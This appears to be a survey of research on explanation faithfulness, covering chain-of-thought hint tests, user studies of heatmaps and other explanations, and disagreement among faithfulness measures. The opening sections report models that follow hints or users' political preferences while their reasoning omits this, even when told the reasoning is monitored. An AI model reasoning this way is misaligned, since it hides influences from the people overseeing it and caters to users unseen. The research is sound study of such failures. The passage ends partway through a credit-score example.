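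*Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* supports this explanation. It reports a replication on thirty models by a researcher using an automated system from Redwood Research. DeepSeek-R1 looked far more faithful than in Anthropic's study when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, but the result was close to Anthropic's figure when the judge was the older Claude 3 Opus. DeepSeek-R1 also followed wrong hints much less often than Anthropic had reported, and the replication did not establish why.

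The replication also found that all the Claude models tested still followed hints, though wrong ones less often than right ones. This corrects a claim in Anthropic's documentation that recent Claude models hardly use hints any more and that these tests are therefore uninformative. The newest GPT-5.6 models often followed wrong hints and rarely acknowledged them. But their developer releases only a summary of their reasoning, and the full text might contain more acknowledgements.

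All thirty models acknowledged wrong hints more often than right ones. Part of this gap arises because a model that first got a question wrong may solve it on a second attempt without relying on the right hint, so there is no influence to acknowledge. After the researcher removed questions that a model had solved at least once in five attempts without a hint, the median gap fell from 34 to 19 percentage points but persisted in every model. Studies that use only wrong hints, such as Young's, may therefore make reasoning look more faithful than it is when the hint is right.

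### Clues outside the question

A hint in a multiple-choice question is an unusually clear clue. Language models working as agents also read emails, notes and web pages, which may reveal what the user would like to hear. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) built 5,000 test cases with such clues and 100 controls without them. In one case, the model comments on a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the clue reveals the user's political views. The clue appears either in the user's message or in the result of a tool the model appears to have called. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

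They measured how often an answer followed the user's preference, and how often the reasoning behind such an answer stated a decision to do so. The share of silent adoption is then

$$\text{silent adoption} = \text{rate of following} \times (1 - \text{rate of stating it})$$

If half of all answers follow the preference and the reasoning includes this decision in 60 per cent of those, silent adoption is 20 per cent of all answers. All 15 models included the decision in their reasoning less often when the clue came from a tool than when a user message gave it with identical wording. They also included it less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably reduce it.

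An answer can also match the user's preference by chance, since each issue has only two sides, and then there is no influence to report in the reasoning. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the same model took no firm position without the clue, but some coincidences probably remain. If clues from tools influence a model less, a larger share of the matching answers will be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap.

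### Omission and unfaithfulness

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning which omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because no short text can report everything that influenced a network. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, where at least 80 per cent of hint-influenced reasoning did not mention the hint. When they replaced this reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, so the model had been using the text even though the text did not mention the hint.

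They also measured how much of the hint's influence passes through the reasoning. Let $f(x, c)$ be the probability of the hinted answer given question $x$ and reasoning $c$, and let $x_h$ and $c_h$ be the question with the hint and the reasoning it produces:

$$\text{direct effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x_h, c) - f(x, c) \right], \qquad \text{indirect effect} = \mathbb{E}\left[ f(x, c_h) - f(x, c) \right]$$

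The indirect effect is the change in the probability of the hinted answer when the model is given the question without the hint, followed by reasoning it wrote with the hint. If the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4. For hints from a professor, the indirect effect was above zero for every model and dataset, even though the reasoning did not mention the hint.

This refutes the idea that such reasoning is only a story added after the decision. It offers readers little reassurance, however, because a model can write an argument aimed at the hinted answer and then base its answer on that argument. The argument does cause the answer, but it does not show the reader why the model argued for that answer.

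Their other experiment is less convincing. They sampled the reasoning many times and counted how often at least one of $k$ samples mentioned the hint. For one model and the professor's hint, the rate rose to nearly 90 per cent at $k = 16$, which they take as a sign of incompleteness. But if each sample independently had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, the rate would be $1 - 0.87^{16}$, or about 89 per cent, and someone who read a single sample would usually miss the hint. Zaman and Srivastava also report that only 36 per cent of the mentions their judge detected were real, and at least one false detection becomes more likely as the number of samples grows. They repeated their three-dots test on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and got similar results, but this check does not cover the repeated sampling.

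Another approach is to alter the reasoning itself, as Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic did in 2023. They cut it short or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), cutting the reasoning short shows whether the model needs it, while inserting a mistake shows whether it constrains what follows. Neither test would reveal a hint that the reasoning doesn't mention.

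In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning without planting anything, by looking for contradictions. As *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes the method, a model may answer "Yes" to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?", and give reasons each time. One such pair could be an ordinary mistake, but a model that does this consistently for a type of question probably has a tendency to say yes, which its reasoning doesn't mention.

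## Studies of the people who use explanations

An explanation can pass a test of faithfulness even if no one understands it. Some researchers therefore give people explanations and measure how well they use them for tasks such as predicting a model's output, noticing its mistakes or making decisions.

### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, divide evaluations into three levels:

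- **Application-grounded** evaluation puts real users on the real task. If the explanations are for doctors, researchers check whether doctors diagnose better with them.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation gives lay people a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation (forward simulation), or say what change to the input would change the output (counterfactual simulation).
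- **Functionally grounded** evaluation involves no people. Researchers calculate a proxy for quality, such as how few features an explanation mentions.

Testing explanations on real tasks gives the most direct evidence but takes the most time and money. According to *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), researchers who study language models rarely run such tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them.

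Randomisation and removal tests involve no people, so they belong to the functionally grounded level. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* describes that level as checking how well an explanation reflects the model. People's opinions cannot establish what a model computes, so a test of faithfulness needs validation from them only if someone treats a good score as a sign that the explanation will help its users.

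### What slows readers down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) studied which kinds of complexity make an explanation hard to use. They wrote sets of rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that participants could not rely on what they already knew. One rule was that an alien who is calm, or grumpy in rainy weather, should get dairy or vegetables. Participants had to predict a recommendation, check one, or say whether changing one fact would change the answer.

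They recruited 900 people online for six experiments and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long.

| Kind of complexity | Range tested | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|
| Newly defined concepts | 1 to 5 | About 20 seconds |
| Length | 2 to 10 lines, with 2 or 5 outcomes per line | About 10 seconds |
| Repeated conditions | 2 to 5 appearances | A few seconds at most, not statistically significant |

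People were also 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name than when the rules spelled it out each time. Lage and colleagues had expected the opposite. None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy before speed. The exclusions also limit the results to people who could already do the task.

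The ranking is useful to designers because methods such as LIME limit an explanation's length but not the number of new ideas in it. However, the rules did not come from a trained model, so the experiments measure only how easy the rules were to use.

### A clear model whose mistakes people missed

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people make better judgements when they can see a simple model's internals. Across four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose typical apartments for which the two-feature and eight-feature models made the same rounded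 predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants followed those of the eight-feature model, whose coefficients were hidden. On typical apartments, they would have done better to follow the two-feature model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

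The researchers also invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model overpriced it because it adds the same amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the model's coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who could not, even though the coefficients show its cause.

This happened in three of the four experiments. In the other, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and seeing the coefficients made no difference. The effect also disappeared when a message warned participants that the apartment was unusual. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect information overload, with the extra numbers distracting people from noticing that the apartment is unusual. The effect of the warning is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

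The explanation was completely faithful here because the coefficients are the model. The experiments are evidence against the assumption that a transparent model will by itself protect its users from mistakes. They do not refute Rudin's argument that experts can find faults by inspecting such a model, since the researchers used the large bathroom coefficient to work out which apartments the model would misprice.

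### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict the behaviour of neural networks. Their 32 participants were students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and they gave 2,166 responses. One network judged whether sentences from film reviews were positive, and the other predicted from census-style records whether a person earned more than $50,000. The study compared five kinds of explanation:

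- **LIME** listed the five most influential features.
- **Anchor** gave a rule that makes the same prediction very likely whenever it applies.
- **Prototype** showed the most similar training example, much as ProtoPNet does.
- **Decision boundary** changed the input step by step until the prediction flipped.
- **Composite** combined the other four.

The students predicted the network's outputs before and after they saw explanations, and the change in their accuracy measured how much the explanations helped. In the forward test, the students made predictions for different examples from the ones explained, because a LIME explanation includes the predicted probability and would reveal the answer. In the counterfactual test, they saw the explanation for one input and predicted the output for an altered version of it. Hase and Bansal also chose the original inputs so that the network was wrong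 on half of them, which meant students could not succeed just by knowing the right label.

The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
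| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and they are weak evidence that those two methods help. The table contains 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would reach the usual threshold by chance if no explanation helped. The margins of error were about 8 to 13 points, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

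An explanation can be accurate and still not help, as one example shows. The network judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes this prediction likely. The students then had to predict the output for a version that replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule did not help them because it applies only to sentences that contain "bittersweet".

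The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated explanations higher. On film reviews, raising a rating from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points in the students' accuracy. Researchers who only ask people whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether it helps.

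### Spotting fake reviews with a machine's advice

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, studied people's own decisions instead of their predictions about a model. Online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or written to deceive. A linear classifier did this with 87 per cent accuracy. Each condition had 80 workers, who judged 20 reviews each. Where workers saw a heatmap, it highlighted the ten words with the largest weights in the classifier.

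| Help given | Workers' accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1 |
| Classifier's answer | 61.9 |
| Classifier's answer and two similar reviews | 69.7 |
| Classifier's answer and heatmap | 72.5 |
| Classifier's answer and a statement that it is 87 per cent accurate | 74.6 |

The heatmap improved decisions only slightly when workers did not see the classifier's answer. Together with the answer, it raised accuracy by 10.6 points, but this does not show that workers understood the classifier better. They may simply have followed its advice more often. With the heatmap, they followed it 78.7 per cent of the time. If they had done so regardless of whether it was right, their expected accuracy would have been

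$$0.787 \times 0.87 + 0.213 \times 0.13 \approx 0.712$$

because a worker who rejects a wrong answer is right. This is only about one point below their actual accuracy, so greater compliance accounts for nearly all of the benefit.

Lai and Tan also tried a heatmap that highlighted words at random. Workers who saw it followed the classifier 73.4 per cent of the time, significantly more often than workers who saw only the classifier's answer. The real heatmap was more persuasive, so its content had some effect, but much of its influence did not depend on its accuracy. Workers also trusted the classifier more when told it was only 50 per cent accurate, no better than chance, than when told nothing about its accuracy.

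Löfström and colleagues say users have "appropriate trust" when they can tell correct predictions from wrong ones and act accordingly. In Lai and Tan's study, workers followed correct predictions more often than wrong ones in every condition, but the difference was not statistically significant when they saw the real heatmap.

### Finding a faulty model

In their 2020 study of planted faults, Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether people could use heatmaps to reject a bad model. The 54 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, acted as quality testers at a company that sells a dog-breed classifier. They saw photographs with the model's predicted breeds and heatmaps, then rated from 1 to 5 how ready the model was for sale.

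Participants firmly rejected models that gave wrong breeds, mostly citing the wrong labels as their reason. A model that relies on backgrounds is harder to judge. The researchers trained one on photographs in which each breed had its own background, such as blue sky for Chihuahuas, and tested it on photographs with the same backgrounds, so its labels presumably looked right. The table gives the average ratings.

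| Heatmap | Normal model | Model trained with telltale backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people fail to identify defective models from attributions. This conclusion is too strong for the gradient and SmoothGrad, because ratings fell by more than 1.5 points and most participants noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected. But with Integrated Gradients, participants rated the faulty model slightly higher than the normal one. The study had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show exactly how much the maps contributed.

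*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), a follow-up with 200 participants, added such a group, and only some participants were told that the model might rely on a false clue. As its title indicates, explanations may not reveal a false clue that the user does not already suspect.

Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, divided 180 students into nine groups and showed them a bird classifier. One group saw no explanations. Five groups saw heatmaps made by Grad-CAM, LIME, SmoothGrad, LRP or a method related to Grad-CAM. The other three saw explanations based on concepts, contrasts or counterfactual changes to the image. The students then predicted which images the classifier would get right.

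The heatmap groups did no better than the group without explanations, while the groups with concepts and counterfactuals did significantly better. Students rated the usefulness of the heatmaps between 1.5 and 2.1 out of 9, and that of the alternatives between 6.1 and 7.4. The paper does not report the accuracy figures behind its main result, so readers cannot tell how large the differences were.

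Akula and Zhu use "attention" in their title to mean heatmaps in general, and their study did not test the attention weights that Jain and Wallace examined. They assume from earlier work that the heatmaps are faithful, so their experiment cannot show whether people were unable to use faithful explanations or the explanations failed because they were unfaithful.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

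Individual studies disagree, so Haag (2026) combined their results in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. It uses data from 4,589 participants to compare decisions made with explained AI advice to unaided decisions. This comparison measures the combined effect of the advice and the explanation. In Lai and Tan's experiment, for example, it would give a gain of 21.4 points, of which 10.8 came from the classifier's answer alone. An earlier version, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), found that explained advice improved people's performance but that the explanations were not the decisive reason.

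Giving people an AI's advice with an explanation may also be a poor way to combine human and machine judgment. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people in 16 conditions with explanations, including Lai and Tan's data. It tested an alternative in which a person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. This was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It did worse on the hotel reviews, where people working alone were barely better than chance, so the second person's decision was little better than a guess.

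*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites another meta-analysis, which found that, on average, people and AI together do not outperform the better of the two alone. The 2025 paper argues that this conclusion is too pessimistic because researchers have paid too little attention to what people learn from working with AI.

Some experiments have found benefits from explanations. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology* found that lay readers of radiology reports made more accurate decisions when the AI's output came with an explanation. But making explanations more persuasive does not seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 per cent of participants who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral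 explanations and lower with explanations written to be extremely persuasive or barely persuasive.

*Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead trained explanations to suit the way people decide. Participants judged whether a person or an AI had written a text, and they were right 63.8 per cent of the time with these explanations. Five other kinds of explanation helped people recognise human writing, but people recognised at most half of the AI-written texts with each of them.

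The same paper shows a risk in replacing participants with language models, which are cheaper and faster. A language model reached 76.4 per cent accuracy with the explanations from before this training, while people were close to chance. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that a language model can predict another model's output without using the explanation. Its success is then weak evidence that the explanation would help a person.

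### What organisations used explanations for

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with about 50 people at some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use explanation tools, and the others described how their organisations used them. Feature attribution was the most common technique, usually with Shapley values.

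The main users were the engineers who built the models and wanted to debug them. Bhatt and colleagues found that explanations rarely reached the people whom the models' decisions affected. Their interviewees gave several reasons:

- The explanations often disagreed with experts' understanding, sometimes because the model had learned a misleading correlation.
- Some kinds of explanation took too long to compute while a user waited.
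- Realistic counterfactual examples were hard to find.
- Explanations might leak private information about the model or its data.

The study also lists eight deployments and the mathematical criterion each organisation used to judge its explanations. The explanations were for engineers in five deployments, and for loan officers, insurance risk analysts and content moderators in the other three. In those three, the criterion was completeness, which ensures that the attributions add up correctly but not that people can use them.

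Many organisations also tried to minimise the difference between explanations and experts' intuition. This makes explanations more plausible but not more faithful. Most of the organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a group that develops good practice for AI, so they may have been more careful than others. The interviews describe practice in 2019, which may have changed since.

### Useful, persuasive and faithful

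These experiments alone cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Lai and Tan's random heatmap changed people's decisions even though it contained no information about the classifier. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, people had the model's exact coefficients and still missed its mistake.

Tests in which people predict a model's output come closer to checking whether an explanation is accurate, because the right answer depends on the model. But people can also pass these tests with a false explanation. For example, someone who relied on the surrogate that matched every arrest prediction in the data would predict all of those cases correctly while wrongly believing that the model used group membership.

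One reply is that a faithful explanation is pointless if nobody can use it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that users' behaviour, rather than the modeller's intuition, should determine what counts as interpretable. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures an explanation's value by how much it improves the accuracy of people's decisions. It reanalysed two experiments and found that explanations reliably helped people detect deceptive text but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, where the explanations offered little information that people did not already have. For example, a heatmap that marks "great" in a film review may be faithful, but the reader already knows what the word means.

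Faithfulness is not enough, as the reply says, since a printout of a network's weights is faithful and nearly useless. Whether usefulness can replace faithfulness depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to recognise AI-written text can judge an explanation by the decisions it leads to. A hospital that wants to know whether its X-ray classifier relies on the type of machine needs an explanation that is true of the classifier. A false explanation could reassure the staff and even improve their decisions on familiar images, then mislead them when the hospital buys a new machine.

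## When the measures of faithfulness disagree

A hospital that wanted to check whether an explanation accurately describes how its X-ray classifier works would first have to choose a measure of faithfulness. Researchers have proposed many and found that they often rank the same explanations differently.

### Checks borrowed from psychology

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) applied to these measures the standards psychologists use for questionnaires. A measure is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Nobody can check the validity of a saliency measure directly without knowing the correct maps, but a valid measure has to be reliable, so they tested reliability.

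They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and made maps for its 10,000 test images with the gradient, gradient times input, Deep Taylor Decomposition and a version of SHAP. A Sobel edge filter served as a control. They scored the maps in three ways:

- **Most relevant first** is the AOPC of the deletion test, so a high value is good.
- **Least relevant first** removes the lowest-ranked pixels first, so a low value is good.
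- **Single-pixel correlation** compares the attributions of 100 pixels with the fall in the model score when each of those pixels is replaced alone.

One check was whether a measure ranks the methods in the same order from image to image. They used Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Researchers often regard an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest alpha was 0.48, for most relevant first with the average colour as the replacement. Without the edge filter, which this measure consistently ranked low, alpha fell to 0.37. With random colours as the replacement, it was 0.13.

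A low alpha is weaker evidence against a measure than it seems, because each "rater" here is a different image, whereas psychologists' raters all judge the same people. If the gradient is faithful for one photograph and saturated for another, even a perfect measure would rank it differently on the two. A low alpha still matters to a doctor reading a single map, because the method with the best average may not be the best for that image.

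Tomsett and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between pairs of measures across the images.

| Measures compared | Gradient | Gradient times input | SHAP | Deep Taylor | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and single-pixel correlation | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Most relevant first, with average and with random colours | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.57 |

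They conclude that the measures do not necessarily capture the same concept. The middle row may show more disagreement than it appears to, because a high value is good on one of its measures and bad on the other. If the correlations use the raw scores, SHAP maps that did well on one measure tended to do badly on the other, probably because some images are easy to disrupt no matter which pixels one replaces.

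The ranking of methods also reversed. When parts of the image were replaced with the average colour, gradient times input did best if the most relevant parts were replaced first and worst if the least relevant parts were replaced first. The edge filter and Deep Taylor did best on the second test. The edge filter ignores the network, but it did well because it gives low values to large plain areas, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information.

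Tomsett and colleagues used one network and one dataset, and say their results show only that such measures *can* be unreliable. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* extended the analysis to eight datasets and more measures, and most pairs of measures again correlated weakly. On ImageNet, however, versions of the same measure that differed only in how they masked pixels had correlations of 0.54 to 0.92.

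### Comparisons on text

In one film-review sentence, Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, found that LIME came last of four methods by sufficiency. It came first by another measure, the share of words one has to remove before the predicted class changes. They therefore looked for a way to score the measures themselves, which they call diagnosticity:

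$$D(F) = P(F \text{ prefers } u \text{ to } v \mid u \text{ is more faithful than } v)$$

Nobody knows for certain which of two explanations is more faithful, so Chan and colleagues paired explanations from real methods with lists of random numbers and assumed that the real explanations were more faithful. Of the six measures they tested, comprehensiveness and sufficiency did best, and measures that register only a change of class did worst.

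This is a weak test, since a measure can score LIME above random numbers and still rank LIME and Integrated Gradients in the wrong order. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) raised the average diagnosticity of comprehensiveness from 0.394 to 0.529 and of sufficiency from 0.349 to 0.462 by using softer versions of both. Random guessing would score 0.5, so even the improved values are poor unless many comparisons were ties. The measures still ranked different attribution methods best. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends diagnosticity to written explanations by editing the models.

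Measures of faithfulness also disagree for written explanations. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two yes-or-no measures disagreed on 48 per cent of explanations for one set of questions, averaged over four language models. Two unrelated measures would disagree on 50 per cent if each classified half the explanations as faithful.

### Methods that disagree

Even before measuring faithfulness, people who use explanations often find that different methods give different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, their order and their signs. Nearly all thought attribution values could not be compared across methods.

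Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. On tables of criminal records and loan applications, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On photographs, the correlation between LIME's and Kernel SHAP's rankings of image segments was 0.90, while the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad over single pixels was 0.001.

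The disagreement on tabular data fits the difference between sensitivity and contribution. For the score $2x_1 + x_2$ at the point (1, 5), the gradient, which measures sensitivity, is (2, 1), while gradient times input, which measures contribution, is (2, 5). They rank the two features in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct. Sarpong and Commey trace many such conflicts to choices that users rarely see, such as the baseline, the path from it to the input, or what it means for a feature to be absent. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices.

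Krishna and colleagues suggest another cause, that complex models are harder to explain and so methods may go wrong in different ways. They found that disagreement about neural networks was similar to or stronger than disagreement about logistic regression. Both causes could contribute, but complexity cannot explain the disagreement about logistic regression.

In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of conflicting explanations of one network and said which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP 67 per cent of the time when it was in the pair, compared with 7 per cent for gradient times input. Common reasons for a choice were the method's theory or publication date, a match with intuition, and the habit of using LIME or SHAP for tabular data. Of 14 participants who had met disagreements at work, seven had personal rules for choosing, five had no way to choose, and two suggested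 using a measure of fidelity, which would still require them to decide which measure to use.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) instead trains models so that explanation methods agree about them. This spares users conflicting explanations, but explanations that agree can still be wrong.

### Three measures on one formula

A small example shows that measures can disagree even when nobody has made an error. Suppose a lender's model calculates a risk score

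$$s = 0.5 \max(x_1, x_2) + 0.3\,x_3$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are reports of the same missed payment from two credit agencies, and $x_3$ is a high card balance. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, so removing a feature means setting it to 0. An applicant with all three features has a score of 0.8.

| Rationale | Score with it alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Score without it | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
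|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{x_1\}$ | 0.5 | **0.3** | 0.8 | 0 |
| $\{x_3\}$ | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.3** |

One agency's report ranks above the card balance on sufficiency because it raises the score more. It ranks below the card balance on comprehensiveness because the other agency's report makes up for its removal. The measures still disagree when the explanation can include two features. One report and the card balance, $\{x_1, x_3\}$, are then best on sufficiency, while the two reports, $\{x_1, x_2\}$, are best on comprehensiveness.

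Infidelity is the average squared error when attributions are used to predict how much the score falls after features are removed. Even this single measure can give conflicting results, depending on which features one removes.

| Attribution | Infidelity, features removed singly | Infidelity, all removed together |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0.3) | **0** | 0.25 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) | 0.04 | **0** |

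The attributions in the second row are the Shapley values. Those in the first row correctly show that removing either agency's report alone changes nothing.

These conflicts all come from the overlap between the two reports. If the model simply added the features, as in $0.25x_1 + 0.25x_2 + 0.3x_3$, then $\{x_3\}$ would win on both measures of rationales, and (0.25, 0.25, 0.3) would have zero infidelity whichever features one removed. In any model where each feature contributes separately, a rationale $R$ satisfies

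$$\text{comprehensiveness}(R) + \text{sufficiency}(R) = s(x) - s(0)$$

where $s(0)$ is the score with every feature removed. The right side is the same for every rationale, so the one with the highest comprehensiveness always has the lowest sufficiency.

### The assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg had already identified this kind of independence as an assumption of removal tests. They found three assumptions in the literature on faithfulness:

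- **The model assumption:** two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. Researchers rely on this when they judge a surrogate by how often its outputs match the model's, or reject attention weights because another network makes the same predictions with different ones.
- **The prediction assumption:** on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. Tests of stability rely on this.
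- **The linearity assumption:** some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. Removal tests rely on this.

Each of these assumptions has exceptions. A surrogate that uses group membership can match every prediction of a model that uses prior offences. The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ can give the same output at two neighbouring points while depending on a different feature at each. The lender's model breaks the linearity assumption.

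Jacovi and Goldberg expect that researchers can find a counterexample to the faithfulness of any explanation method, because an explanation simplifies the model. They consider it unproductive to keep looking for counterexamples and want researchers to assess how faithful a method is instead. A method might be faithful enough for film reviews but not for question answering, or for some regions of the input but not others.

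Grading explanations would be more useful than listing their failures, but the measures use different scales. For the lender's model, $\{x_1\}$ gets the better grade on sufficiency and the lowest possible on comprehensiveness. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the formal definition as a challenge for the field.

Jacovi and Goldberg reject people's opinions of an explanation, human-marked answers and users' performance as measures of faithfulness. To show the problem with users' performance, they imagine a system whose heatmaps mark random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with these maps, even though every map would be false, because a nonsensical map would warn them of an error.

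### One requirement with missing details

Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega offer an account of why the scales differ in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They divide a measure into the comparisons it makes between the input and altered inputs, the rule for judging the model's response to each, and the way of combining the judgements. They rebuilt eight measures in this form, each of which ranks explanations exactly as the original does. Four of them are:

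| Measure | Comparisons | Rule for judging | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Randomly altered inputs | The attributions should predict the change in the score | Average |
| AOPC | Inputs with more and more top-ranked features replaced | The score should fall | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score should fall | A single comparison |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score should stay high | A single comparison |

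Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for the disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as they do about fairness. They may share one idea that leaves important details open. Or the measures may all capture the same quantity imperfectly, in which case better measurement would make them agree.

They argue for the second. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and one can only judge the accuracy of a definite claim, which a rationale alone does not provide. Someone who highlights $x_1$ may mean that the model needs it, which is false here, or that it supports much of the score by itself, which is true. Once people settle which claim they mean, that claim determines which measure to use.

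That argument is convincing for the lender's model, where all the measurements are exact. It is less conclusive about the literature as a whole, because the framework includes only measures based on a fixed model's scores on different inputs. The eight measures were therefore bound to share a standard. The framework excludes ROAR, which retrains the model, and would also exclude a test of whether the network's internal computation runs through the features in the explanation. Shanklin and colleagues themselves give that test as an example of what a rival idea of faithfulness might require.

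### Reasons for a refused loan

They apply their account to credit in the United States, where a lender that turns down an applicant must send a notice giving the "principal reasons". The official interpretation of the rules requires the reasons to describe accurately the factors that the lender scored. It does not require the lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant or to use a particular method of choosing reasons.

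In 2022, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a method that groups related features into factors. It uses Shapley values to calculate how much each factor contributes to the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference applicant. The lender's notice to the applicant then lists the factors with the largest contributions. Shanklin and colleagues asked whether the purpose of the notice justifies two of the choices in this method.

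The reference applicant should fairly clearly be someone just above the threshold for approval. Shanklin and colleagues prefer this choice because the notice should explain why the lender refused the loan instead of approving it. One of the official examples also compares applicants with those at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's researchers illustrated their method with a profile at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature, but the method also allows a reference applicant just above the threshold.

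Factors that act together are harder to treat. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in risk score if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
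| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

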